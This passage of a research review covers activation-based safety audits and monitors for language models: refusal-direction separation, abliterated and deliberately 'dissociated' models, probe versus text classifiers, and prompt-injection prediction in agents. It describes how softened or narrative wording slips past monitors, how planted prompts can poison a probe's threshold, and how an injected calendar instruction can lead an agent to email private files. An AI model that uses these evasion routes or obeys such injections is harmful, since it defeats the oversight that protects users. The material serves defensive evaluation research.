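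Messenger had also chosen the thresholds by looking at these same models. To test them more fairly, Messenger left out one model at a time, reset the thresholds using the other 13, and classified the omitted model as intact, weakened or unsafe. The result matched the expected category for 10 of the 14 models (71%), while calling every model intact would have matched seven. AMS was arguably right in two of the four mismatches. Mistral's label suggested an ordinary chat model, but AMS rated it as critical, and it complied with 95% of the requests. AMS also rated the altered Llama worse than expected, and that model complied with 93%. AMS misclassified the other two models, the altered Gemma and DarkIdol.

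### Four signatures of altered models

A second, optional check in AMS compares a model's direction with that of a trusted original. To pass, the two directions must have a cosine similarity above 0.8, and the separation must change by less than 20%. Messenger uses both checks to sort altered models into four classes.

AMS most reliably detects models with no safety training, namely the base models and the two Dolphin models. Their separation is below 1.5, and little is left to compare with an original.

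Two classes come from *abliteration*, which edits a model's weights to remove the refusal direction. In the Llama version, separation fell from 5.67 to 3.33 and the direction turned sharply, with a cosine similarity to the original as low as 0.30. The Gemma version is the second class, and its maker used a different procedure under the same name. Its separation fell only from 4.66 to 4.54 and its direction turned much less, with an average similarity of 0.84, yet it complied with every request. Scanning more layers didn't distinguish the altered Gemma from the original, because their separation was nearly the same at each one.

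Messenger counts the altered Gemma as a success for the second check, but the reported figures only weakly support this. At the layer where the original model had the largest separation, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had fallen by about 15%, both within the check's limits. The similarity was as low as 0.70 at other layers, so whether the check catches this model depends on which layers it covers.

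DarkIdol is the only example of the fourth class, in which both separation and direction stay intact. Its separation was at least 4.01 at every layer scanned. It complied with 97% of the requests, yet neither check flags it. Its developer hasn't documented the training, but Messenger suggests that the training may have changed only the last layers or the final choice of words, leaving the middle layers as they were.

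Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, which suggests another explanation. The prompts in AMS differ in harmfulness, so a high separation may show only that the model still recognises harmful prompts. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) supports this, since its detector still picked out harmful prompts in models that could no longer refuse. The paper also reports that, at the same depth, harmful prompts lay further than harmless ones from a reference direction in one small Qwen model but closer to it in another, so a rule fitted to one model would fail in the other.

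Messenger recommends using AMS for quick triage, then running a behavioural test on any model that passes. This fits the results, since all the false reassurance came from models that passed.

### Equal recognition, unequal behaviour

If separation mostly reflects recognition of harmful prompts, models that behave very differently might still separate the same prompts equally well. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case. It compares the base version of Llama-3-8B with two versions trained to be safer, one on stock refusals and one on explanations tailored to each request. A safety classifier flagged 92.5% of the base model's replies to harmful requests, compared with 44.6% after training on stock refusals and 35.6% after training on explanations. Yet probes on the activations just before the reply distinguished harmful from harmless prompts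 with about 99.7% accuracy in all three models, at early, middle and final layers.

Although their probe accuracies were equal, the two safer versions also differed in how well their safety lasted after further training on maths problems. The refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% in the version trained on stock refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% in the other.

The result seems to contradict AMS, where base models barely separated harmful from harmless prompts. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues took all the harmful prompts from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, and they point out that a probe could succeed by recognising each dataset's topics or phrasing. Messenger's pairs share most of their wording. The measures also differ, because a trained probe can use a small but consistent difference that subtracting averages would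 miss. Neither experiment settles how well a base model recognises harm. Probe accuracy also can't rank models when the prompts are so easy that the models all score near 100%.

### The chat-format confound

An auditor with access to both the base and the chat version of a model can compare them to see what safety training changed. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, shows that the obvious method, subtracting the base model's activations from the chat model's, is misleading because it mixes the effects of training with those of the chat template. Developers wrap a chat model's input in this template, which marks where each turn begins and ends, while a base model normally receives plain text.

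Nakamura measured the error from mismatched formats in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using 200 harmful requests. For each model, Nakamura counted how many directions were needed to capture 95% of the change in activations, averaged over the layers. In Llama, the count was about 46 with mismatched formats and 12 when both versions received the same template. The mismatch roughly doubled the count in Gemma and Qwen. An auditor who did not use the same template for both versions would conclude that alignment had changed the model in far more ways than it had.

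Matching the template still didn't reveal the direction related to refusal, because much of the remaining change was common to harmful and harmless prompts. Nakamura removed this common part with a *difference-in-differences*:

safety-specific change = change on a harmful prompt − average change on harmless prompts

Suppose training moves every activation by (5, 0) and moves those for harmful prompts by a further (0, 1). The total change on a harmful prompt is (5, 1), which has a cosine similarity of about 0.20 with the safety-specific direction (0, 1). Subtracting the change on harmless prompts leaves (0, 1). In the real models, the leading direction of the change had a cosine similarity of 0.18 to 0.39 with the refusal direction before this subtraction. After it, the similarity was 0.50 in Qwen, 0.77 in Llama and 0.86 in Gemma.

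Part of this improvement follows from the arithmetic, because the subtraction that gives the chat model's refusal direction is also one of the two subtractions in the difference-in-differences. A separate experiment gives more independent evidence that the changes affect refusal. When Nakamura removed the three leading directions of the template-matched change, refusals fell from 99% to zero in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama. Removing three random directions had little effect.

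Nakamura found that even ordinary contrasts, such as English and French, involve few directions, so the number of directions is not itself a safety score. Matching formats also matters for other comparisons. The separations in *Skin-Deep* persisted when each model received its own chat format, but a peak in the early layers could reflect the input format and have little to do with refusal.

### DangerLens

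Models that refuse equally often can also differ in how easily they lose their safety. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) created such pairs from Qwen1.5 models of three sizes. Both models in a pair received the same safety training, but one had previously trained on harmful examples. After safety training, both complied with fewer than 0.5% of harmful requests on average.

DangerLens translates a model's intermediate activations into words. It estimates how a change at one layer would affect the output, uses this estimate to rank the words in the model's vocabulary, and keeps the top 20. A judge model, which isn't told which checkpoint the words came from, flags those that name a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. Yang and colleagues averaged the number of flagged words over 800 prompts, four points in each reply, and the middle and later layers.

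The models with a harmful history had more of these words on average at all three sizes, but the difference was only about 0.1 words out of 20. The difference was reversed for one of eight hazard types in the smallest model and for two in the largest. How large it was also depended on the translation method. In tests on one training run per model size, there was no difference in the smallest model with a simpler method. Using one shared translation for both members of a pair gave differences of 0.14 to 0.30.

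Finding a hazardous word in a model's internal activations when it refuses isn't alarming in itself, since a model has to represent phishing to recognise a request for help with it. A further training experiment provides more worrying evidence. Yang and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same small amount of new harmful training. Harmful compliance rose to 44.8% in the 4-billion-parameter models with a harmful history and 32.9% in those without one. The figures were 25.4% and 18.5% for the smallest models, and 47.3% and 43.3% for the largest. The difference for the largest models is smaller than the variation between training runs, and the gap in the 4-billion-parameter models disappeared with more training.

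Earlier training can therefore leave traces that don't show up in refusal rates. These traces would be hard to use as an indicator, though, because Yang and colleagues compared each model with a twin whose history they knew. An auditor with a single checkpoint couldn't tell whether its count was 0.1 words too high.

### Dissociated models

Researchers can deliberately produce a much larger gap between refusals and robustness. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* describes *dissociated models*, which refuse harmful requests like the safe models they came from but often comply after a small change to their activations. The researchers built a dissociated model from each of three small chat models and trained an openly harmful version of each for comparison.

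Ordinary tests did not consistently reveal the difference. The dissociated models answered harmless questions about as often as their safe originals, and they complied with direct harmful requests no more often than the originals did. On 15 simple jailbreaks, the dissociated Llama did worse than its original, but the dissociated Gemma did slightly better.

The researchers also trained a probe on each original model to distinguish refusals from compliant replies, using activations averaged over each reply, and applied it unchanged to the dissociated version. The table lists the safe original first and the dissociated model second. The probe's gap is its average score for compliant replies minus its average score for refusals, with a maximum of 1.

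| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with direct harmful requests | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Probe's gap | 0.995 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 0.995 | 0.989 / 0.988 |
| Compliance under bounded perturbation | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Latent Vulnerability Score | 0.22 / 0.56 | 0.23 / 0.71 | 0.08 / 0.22 |

To find the bounded perturbation, the researchers searched one middle layer for the most effective change of limited size. Random changes of the same size led to compliance on at most 12% of prompts, so the dissociated models were not simply sensitive to any disturbance.

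The probe distinguished refusals from other replies almost perfectly, including in the dissociated models. But this result can't be used to certify that a model would still refuse after a small internal change, because the probe measured only undisturbed activations and its training labels contained nothing about robustness.

### The Latent Vulnerability Score

The *Latent Vulnerability Score* (LVS) measures how much safety a model loses relative to the size of the perturbation. For one prompt, it is

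LVS = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / (ln(1 + |δ|) + 0.0001)

where y is the normal reply, y′ is the reply under the perturbation δ, and S is a harmlessness score from a separate model. If a perturbation of length 9 lowers the harmlessness score from 2 to 0.5, the LVS is 1.5/ln(10), or about 0.65. The researchers report the median over prompts. At the layer that their construction targeted, the dissociated models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as their originals, although for Qwen the difference within individual prompts was not clearly above zero.

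A low LVS does not by itself show that a model is safe. The openly harmful models scored close to zero because their replies were already harmful and could not become less safe. The score also depends on the magnitude of a model's activations, so the researchers use it to compare versions of the same model, not to rank Gemma against Llama.

Like steering, these perturbations are a direct risk mainly for open models, but the weakness also appeared under other attacks. The dissociated models reached 80% compliance within five steps of further training on harmful data, while the originals took 10 to 25. An automated search for adversarial text, tested only on Llama, succeeded on 13 of 25 requests against the dissociated version and four of 25 against the original. The researchers don't claim that ordinary prompting would be enough to expose the weakness.

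The safe Qwen model complied on 48% of prompts under the same perturbation, almost as often as the dissociated Gemma. This result makes it hard to divide models simply into robust and fragile ones. Vulnerability of this kind is a matter of degree, and some ordinary models are already quite vulnerable.

### A harmful version as a reference

A different internal measure did reveal the difference without disturbing the model. The researchers computed an axis from the safe original to the openly harmful version, using activations at the last token of the prompt, and scaled it so that the original scored 0 and the harmful version 1. At the targeted middle layer, the dissociated models scored 0.98 to 0.99, even on requests they then refused. By the final layer, their scores had fallen to between 0.10 and 0.41.

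The probe averaged activations over the reply, where the dissociated models resembled their originals, so its result depended heavily on the choice of tokens and training labels. Its failure therefore doesn't show that every passive reading would miss a dissociated model. But the axis had an unusual advantage, since building it required a harmful version of the same model. The researchers had also designed the dissociated models to resemble that version in their middle layers, which partly explains the nearly perfect scores. The axis might do much worse on a hidden weakness with a different origin.

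### Five released models

The construction proves that a model can pass these tests and still be easy to push into harmful compliance, but it doesn't show whether normal training produces such models. The researchers began to study this with a small audit of five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four had safety training, and the fifth was a Dolphin model with its refusals trained away. Since these models had no harmful versions to use as references, the researchers pushed each one along its own refusal direction and searched for effective perturbations, using 60 harmful requests and random controls.

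None of the four safety-trained models showed as large a weakness as the dissociated models. Qwen2.5-7B showed the clearest sign of one. It complied with nine requests without any push, and with 16 when pushed away from refusal, compared with eight under a random push of the same size (p = 0.008). A Llama model that its developers had hardened against internal manipulation complied with no requests under any perturbation.

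The Dolphin model complied with 73% of the requests before any intervention, so it couldn't be used to test whether the audit would detect a hidden weakness in a model of this size. Four safety-trained models are also too few to estimate how common dissociation is. Even if they had been a random sample with no strong case among them, the true share could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence.

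## Monitors that flag harmful requests and replies

Operators use monitors to identify individual dangerous conversations, which audits of whole models can't do. A monitor scores each request or reply, then blocks the suspicious ones or passes them on for a closer check. A *text monitor* reads only the words, usually with a language model trained to label them safe or unsafe. Text monitors already work fairly well, so a probe has to add something, such as using much less compute or making different mistakes.

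### Probes compared with text monitors

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared activation probes with language-model classifiers on the same replies. They trained four probes on activations from one layer of Qwen2.5-32B, using 20,000 labelled replies. The probe designs come from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* and differ in how they combine tokens. The mean probe averages the activations of all tokens, and the last-token probe uses only those of the final token. The rolling probe scores every stretch of 16 tokens and keeps the highest score, while the attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The classifiers were a 7-billion-parameter language model, which the researchers fine-tuned on the same 20,000 replies, and Qwen3Guard, a released safety classifier with 4 billion parameters.

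The test set contained 829 replies, 346 of them harmful, that Qwen2.5-32B wrote under two jailbreaks. The researchers set each alarm threshold to give 5% false positives on a separate set of replies. The last column of the table shows the estimated number of extra arithmetic operations per exchange.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Extra operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 98.6% | 19.0% | 2.3 million |
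| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 95.4% | 10.4% | 10 thousand |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 96.2% | 12.2% | 4.5 million |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 96.8% | 14.5% | 9.1 million |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.995 | 98.3% | 6.2% | 7.0 trillion |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 96.8% | 5.6% | 3.4 trillion |

The text monitors ranked the replies slightly better than the probes did, and they had much lower false-alarm rates. All four probes had false-alarm rates two to four times the 5% target. The separate set contained only 51 safe replies, too few to set such a threshold reliably, but the text monitors used the same 51 and came close to the target.

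Probes need much less extra computation than text monitors because they reuse activations that the model has already computed, whereas a text monitor has to process the whole exchange with a second model. Qwen3Guard needed about 750,000 times as much extra computation as the rolling probe. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports a similar difference, about a millionfold, between probes and medium-sized language models that performed about equally well.

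The rolling probe also did well at flagging harm partway through a reply. It caught 91.3% of harmful replies and falsely flagged 1.7% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard caught 94.8%, usually earlier in the reply, but falsely flagged 5.8%, so an operator could reasonably prefer either.

Much of the probes' performance depends on reading activations from the same model that writes the reply. Guan and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-32B process replies from a small reasoning model, including hidden reasoning that the text monitors didn't see. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.722 and 0.887, compared with 0.916 and 0.955 for the text monitors. In an exploratory test, the monitors used the reasoning to predict which of several attempts at the same prompt would end in a harmful reply. The best probe ranked a harmful attempt above a safe one 61% of the time, compared with 71% and 80% for text monitors that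 read the same reasoning.

### Blocking replies after fine-tuning

A monitor can also compensate for safety that a model has lost. Guan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to prefer safe replies, which lowered its average harmful-compliance rate under two jailbreaks to 5.8%. They then fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, and the rate rose to 50.0%. When they substituted a refusal for every reply the rolling probe flagged, the rate fell to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%.

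This is a large recovery, but the probe used activations from Qwen2.5-32B as it processed each finished conversation, not activations from the fine-tuned model. Nobody had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, so its probe couldn't become outdated in the way that Duan found probes often do after an update. The result therefore doesn't show that a probe on the fine-tuned model's own activations would have worked. This setup also loses the probe's main advantage, because it requires a full pass through a second, larger model.

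Text monitors can also reduce harmful compliance. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, blocking with the rolling probe reduced it from 18.5% to 2.2% under one jailbreak and from 9.6% to 3.5% under the other. Blocking with Qwen3Guard, a text monitor, reduced it to 2.2% and 1.6%. The researchers had set the thresholds using the same two kinds of attack, and nobody adapted the attacks to get past the monitor.

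### Requests the model refuses and requests it answers

Recall counts every harmful request equally, including those the model would refuse anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measures recall separately for the harmful requests that a model answers, where a miss does the most damage.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model write two more versions of each, so that every request had an indirect, a direct and a blunt wording. Two judge models checked that the aim stayed the same. On a sample of 100 requests, two human annotators found the aim unchanged in 97% and 100% of cases. They usually identified the indirect version as the least explicit, but they often couldn't tell the direct version from the blunt one, so the indirect results are the most trustworthy.

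Karne gave Gemma-4-31B each version eight times and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. To test whether the indirect requests were simply milder, Karne graded the answers against the original requests. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in a softer version, two automatic graders agreed that 297 had received at least one harmful answer. Human annotators rated nearly all of a sample harmful.

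Karne then tested three internal monitors and four text monitors. The internal ones were a linear probe, an attention probe and Latent Guard, Zhao and colleagues' monitor based on the harmfulness reading. Latent Guard needs no training beyond computing two averages. Its score is

score = cos(x, m₁) − cos(x, m₀)

where x is the activation at the last token of the request, m₁ is the average activation for 100 harmful requests, m₀ is the average for 100 harmless ones, and cos is cosine similarity. The monitor averages this score over several layers.

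Each monitor's threshold flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. The table gives results for the indirect versions.

| Monitor | Reads | AUROC | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | Activations | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
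| Qwen3Guard | Text | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | Text | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |

The linear probe caught about 206 of the 307 requests that the model refused and 71 of the 340 that it answered. Roughly three-quarters of its correct alarms were for requests that the model refused anyway. These alarms don't prevent a harmful answer, but they could help an operator identify users who keep trying, so Karne's argument that they add nothing seems slightly too strong.

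AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it isn't measured at a single threshold. A harmful request that scores above 95% of ordinary prompts contributes 0.95 to the average that makes up AUROC, but a monitor set to flag only the top 1% of ordinary prompts would miss it. Loosening the thresholds helped only in part. Even when the internal monitors flagged 10% of ordinary prompts, they missed between 93 and 170 of the 344 requests that had avoided the model's refusals through softer wording.

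The answered and refused groups contain different requests, so the gap in recall could partly reflect differences in severity. Karne found the same gap for the text monitors taken together in all eight categories of harm. The gap also appeared with a second target model, Qwen3-32B. There, three of the four text monitors caught a clearly larger share of the refused indirect requests than of the answered ones, while gpt-oss-safeguard caught about the same share of both. The best evidence that wording matters comes from comparing versions of the same request.

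### A shared error

Karne measured the model's harmfulness reading along the direction that Latent Guard uses, in standard deviations of the reading over ordinary prompts. Among the indirect versions, refused requests averaged +3.1 and answered ones +1.2. Latent Guard's threshold of +2.1 lies between these averages. For the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in a softer version, the softer version's reading was 3.8 standard deviations lower on average.

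Softer wording therefore lowers the model's harmfulness reading, and the model tends to answer. A monitor built on that reading is then less likely to flag the request. Karne didn't steer the target model, so the results don't prove that the lower reading causes the answer, but they do show why the monitor misses harmful requests that the model answers.

The refusal reading also fell. Softer wording therefore tends to remove the warning sign that Zhao and colleagues found in some jailbreaks, a high harmfulness reading paired with a low refusal reading.

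In these cases, the internal measure indicates that a harmful request is harmless, and the model responds as if it were. The usual worry is that internal measures and output will diverge, but an operator who investigated only divergences would miss these cases. Agreement is reassuring only if the two sources are unlikely to make the same mistake, and a model's activations and replies have a great deal in common.

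The result also depends on what the reading is meant to predict. At its 1% threshold, the refusal reading was high for 94% of the indirect requests that the model refused and 27% of those it answered. It therefore predicted the model's behaviour quite well, but it missed 73% of the harmful requests that the model answered. A study that validated the reading only against the model's refusals would count most of these misses as successes. Detecting errors that the reading shares with the model requires labels from another source, such as people who know the original requests.

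The text monitors have a similar weakness, although they don't use the target model's activations. Karne computed the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations for blunt and indirect versions of requests. Adding half of that difference to the classifier's activations for indirect requests raised the share it flagged from 26% to 91%, while adding a random direction of the same length had almost no effect. A direction computed only from harmless requests at different levels of explicitness raised the share to 70%. Bluntness alone can therefore lead this classifier to flag a request as unsafe.

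Combining monitors helped little. gpt-oss-safeguard, the best single monitor, missed 153 of the 344 requests. Karne tried all 21 pairs, raising an alarm if either monitor did and keeping false positives at 1%, and none missed fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. All seven monitors combined this way missed 184, because each needed a stricter threshold to keep total false alarms down. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one pair, which missed 133.

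### Retraining a text monitor

To fix this, Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on examples in which explicitness no longer indicates harm, using 450 of the requests for training and the other 197 for testing. The model answered 105 of the test requests when they were worded indirectly. Qwen3Guard caught 24% of those 105 before training, 42% after training on the original wordings, and 98% after training on all three versions.

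Retraining the classifier also raised its false-alarm rate on harmless requests with indirect wording from 0.6% to 16.1%. In the new training data, only harmful requests had indirect wording, so the classifier had learned to treat it as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests at all three levels of explicitness reduced the false-alarm rate to 1.1% and left recall at 89%.

This version also flagged 9.4% of harmless questions that contain a violent word, such as how to kill a computer process, compared with 0.4% before any training. Training with more harmless examples containing such words, and with a penalty for changing the scores of harmless prompts, reduced this to 4.8% and kept recall at 88%. But recall on a separate set of harmful requests that use persuasion fell from 36% to 23%, which was still higher than the original classifier's 8%.

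Karne tried a more obvious remedy, adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training on original wordings, but recall on the answered requests fell from 42% to 4%. Many of the added prompts approach sensitive subjects indirectly, so the classifier learned to treat that style as safe.

The remedy worked for Llama Guard 3 too, but Karne didn't retrain any internal monitors. A probe trained on all three versions might find some other trace of the request's aim in the activations. It would need the same checks on harmless text, since it could learn the same shortcuts.

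### Probes in production

Google and Anthropic both published work on production probes in 2026. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, including several kinds of input that differed from the training data. The table shows the share of attacks each monitor missed. The researchers chose the "selected probe" for further experiments. This probe computes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. The researchers trained all three probes without long prompts.

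| Type of attack | Mean linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests within very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn malicious | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

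The probes' similar performance on short requests gave little indication of how much they would differ on long ones. Keeping the highest score prevents a long prompt from diluting a short attack, but it can create false alarms because a long prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One variant caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe.

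The narrative attacks resemble Karne's indirect requests. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro work each attack into a story and used an automatic check to confirm that the response was still harmful. The selected probe missed these attacks nearly five times as often as short plain requests, and the text monitor missed them more than twice as often. This fits the explicitness effect, although the stories also changed other features of the attacks.

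The researchers also combined the two kinds of monitor. The probe decided the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than either monitor alone, though the uncertainty was wide. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one of the researchers behind the Gemini probes writes that a language model is usually better for classification, with exceptions such as when cost matters. The combination follows this advice by using the more expensive language model only when the probe is uncertain.

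*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that screens for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. Harmless exchanges flagged by mistake therefore made up at most 0.05% of traffic, but the refusal rate doesn't show what share of the flags were mistakes.

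People hired to break the system, which uses a probe, found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. An earlier version without a probe had five in 569,000. The rate was lower with the probe, but one vulnerability is too few to show that the probe made the difference. The clearer gain is that cost fell by a factor of about eight.

On roughly 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe combined with a text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than two text classifiers together. The probe's scores also correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. This seems to conflict with Karne's finding that combining monitors barely helps. One likely reason is that Cunningham's monitors are given the reply as well as the request, and a harmful reply may be explicit even when the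 request was not. Running Karne's requests and the replies to them through both a probe and a text classifier would test this explanation.

Probes in production also encounter smaller changes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that changes in numerical precision or batch size do not harm probes that read a fixed prompt. Typos matter more. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that a typo strongly rotates the activation at the affected token and that the effect fades quickly over later tokens. A probe that reads only one token could therefore be sensitive to where a typo falls.

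Resetting a probe's threshold on stored harmless prompts after a model update can let an attacker weaken the probe by adding prompts to that store. Shire and Kim tested this attack. With 1,000 stored prompts and a target of flagging 1% of harmless prompts, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so adding ten harmful prompts with very high scores is enough to raise it to their level. After the attack, the reset probes flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Operators therefore need to protect the stored prompts as carefully as the probe, and to test the reset threshold on known harmful requests as well as harmless ones.

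## Predicting an agent's unsafe actions

An AI agent can do harm even when its user asks for nothing harmful. For example, a user may ask it to look up an appointment, and the calendar entry it opens may contain an attacker's instruction to email private files to a stranger. This attack, called *indirect prompt injection*, succeeds only if the agent obeys the instruction. Many agents read the instruction and still continue with the user's task, so detecting the planted text is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

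*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) distinguishes two things a monitor might detect. *Exposure* means the agent's context contains injected content, and *commitment* means the agent will make the unsafe tool call.

### Detecting the planted instruction

It is fairly easy to detect from an agent's activations whether it has been exposed to a prompt injection. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks and some tool results contain prompt injections. Just before each of the agent's turns, a linear probe predicted whether the latest tool result contained an injection. At the best layer, AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 on attacks, task areas and agent instructions that were all absent from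 the probe's training data.

The agents' behaviour varied far more. When the agent encountered an injection, the attack succeeded in 24.1% of runs for Qwen3-8B but only 0.4% for GLM-5.2 (about 160 of 39,800). Even a perfect exposure alarm that stopped GLM-5.2 every time it encountered an injection would interrupt about 250 runs for each attack it prevented.

Dong and colleagues also trained a probe on Qwen3-8B to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed. Its AUROC was between 0.825 and 0.891 on the held-out sets, compared with 0.976 for exposure on the hardest set. These figures may overstate how well the probe anticipated the agent's choice, because the data included runs without any injection. Those runs could never count as successful attacks, so the probe could get part of the ranking right just by recognising an injection.

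### Exposure and commitment in the same data

Sinha measured exposure and commitment separately. Qwen2.5-7B received 40 office tasks from AgentDojo, each in one clean version and six versions with different injected goals. In one case, the user asked for the date of the next yoga class, and the calendar data contained an instruction to send an email first. A case counted as unsafe if the model's first tool call used a tool listed as unsafe for that injection. There were 141 unsafe cases, 99 attacked but safe cases and 40 clean cases. Each case had three steps, and the tool call came at the third.

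Sinha first trained a simple probe in the usual way, on unsafe cases against everything else. The probe scores a case by whether its activation is closer to the average for unsafe cases or the average for the rest. Its overall AUROC was 0.736, but it separated unsafe cases from attacked-but-safe ones poorly (0.629). It separated attacked-but-safe cases from clean ones perfectly (1.000), although the agent behaved safely in both.

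The overall figure hides this because it averages over both kinds of safe case. If the probe ranked every unsafe case above every clean one, the average is

(99 × 0.629 + 40 × 1.000) / 139 ≈ 0.736

which matches the reported value. With 990 clean cases instead of 40, the same probe would reach about 0.97 without predicting the agent's choice any better. As an alarm it was nearly useless. Before the tool call, it flagged all 141 unsafe cases, all 99 attacked-but-safe cases and 18 of the clean ones. About 55% of its alarms preceded an unsafe action, when 50% of all cases were unsafe.

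Sinha then retrained the probes on attacked cases only, using activations from the two steps before the tool call. A logistic probe, an ordinary trained linear probe, reached 0.853. Comparing this with 0.629 overstates the effect of changing the training cases, because the type of probe and the steps also changed. On the same two steps, the original simple probe improved from 0.672 to 0.763 after retraining.

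A text classifier that weights words and word pairs by how distinctive they are did as well as the logistic probe, at 0.855. A cruder text classifier reached only 0.793, so using it as the only baseline would have falsely suggested that activations predict unsafe actions better than text does.

Each user task appears in six attacked cases, so a classifier can partly learn which tasks tend to end in unsafe actions. To prevent this, Sinha repeated the test with all versions of a task kept together in either the training or the test data. The table includes these grouped results and replications on two other models, each with 480 attacked cases.

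| AUROC | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all cases: attacked-but-safe against clean | 1.000 | 0.282 | 0.957 |
| Trained on all cases: unsafe against attacked-but-safe, before the call | 0.672 | 0.835 | 0.785 |
| Logistic probe, attacked cases only | 0.853 | 0.896 | 0.912 |
| Same probe, grouped by task | 0.795 | 0.856 | 0.905 |
| Text classifier, attacked cases only | 0.855 | 0.945 | 0.921 |
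| Same classifier, grouped by task | 0.780 | 0.806 | 0.905 |

Probes trained on attacked cases made useful predictions in all three models, but probes trained on all cases learned something different in each. In Mistral, the probe trained on all cases predicted the action fairly well but scored clean cases as more dangerous than attacked cases in which the model acted safely. Sinha notes that 313 of Mistral's 353 safe cases were attacked, which favored learning what distinguishes obedience. That can't be the whole explanation, because the proportion was almost the same for OLMo (279 of 319), where the probe learned both exposure and commitment. Developers therefore can't use the make-up of a probe's training data to infer what it has learned, and need to test the groups separately.

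These predictions are still too weak to block actions by themselves. At a threshold that caught 90% of Qwen's unsafe cases, the logistic probe also flagged 34% of the attacked-but-safe ones, and Sinha did not measure its false alarms on clean traffic. On four other styles of attack, the logistic probe's AUROC fell to 0.572, compared with 0.756 for the simple probe and 0.794 for the text classifier. Qwen also predicted its own behaviour poorly when asked. Its ratings of whether a case contained an attack were nearly perfect, but its ratings of whether it would comply had an AUROC of only 0.615.

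### Missing signal or wrong training contrast

Max Fomin, Elad David and Amit LeVi had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Internal-state probes read the situation, not the action* (2026). Sinha reports that one direction perfectly separated the examples used to build it, but fired on none of 143 contexts recorded just before the model's turn and on none of 342 "prefill" readings from cases where the model then acted unsafely. Their best probe for future behaviour reached 0.801.

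One explanation is that a model's activations may contain little about what it will do before it starts to act. Sinha instead proposes that the training contrast is at fault. If the two sets of training examples differ in their situation, a probe can separate them perfectly without learning anything about the action. The recovery after retraining supports this for Sinha's data, but Sinha did not rerun the earlier experiments and calls the training contrast only "one candidate explanation".

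The failures also differ, since Sinha's first probe fired on every attacked case and Fomin and colleagues' direction fired on none of the cases tested. Both results would fit a probe that responds to the situation rather than the action, if the test contexts in the earlier study lacked whatever the direction had picked up. The best results are closer than the conclusions suggest, since 0.801 is about what Sinha's logistic probe achieved on new tasks (0.795). The comparison is loose because the data differ, but the dispute may partly be over whether 0.8 is good enough. Retraining the earlier probes on cases that share a situation and differ only in the action would help decide between the explanations.

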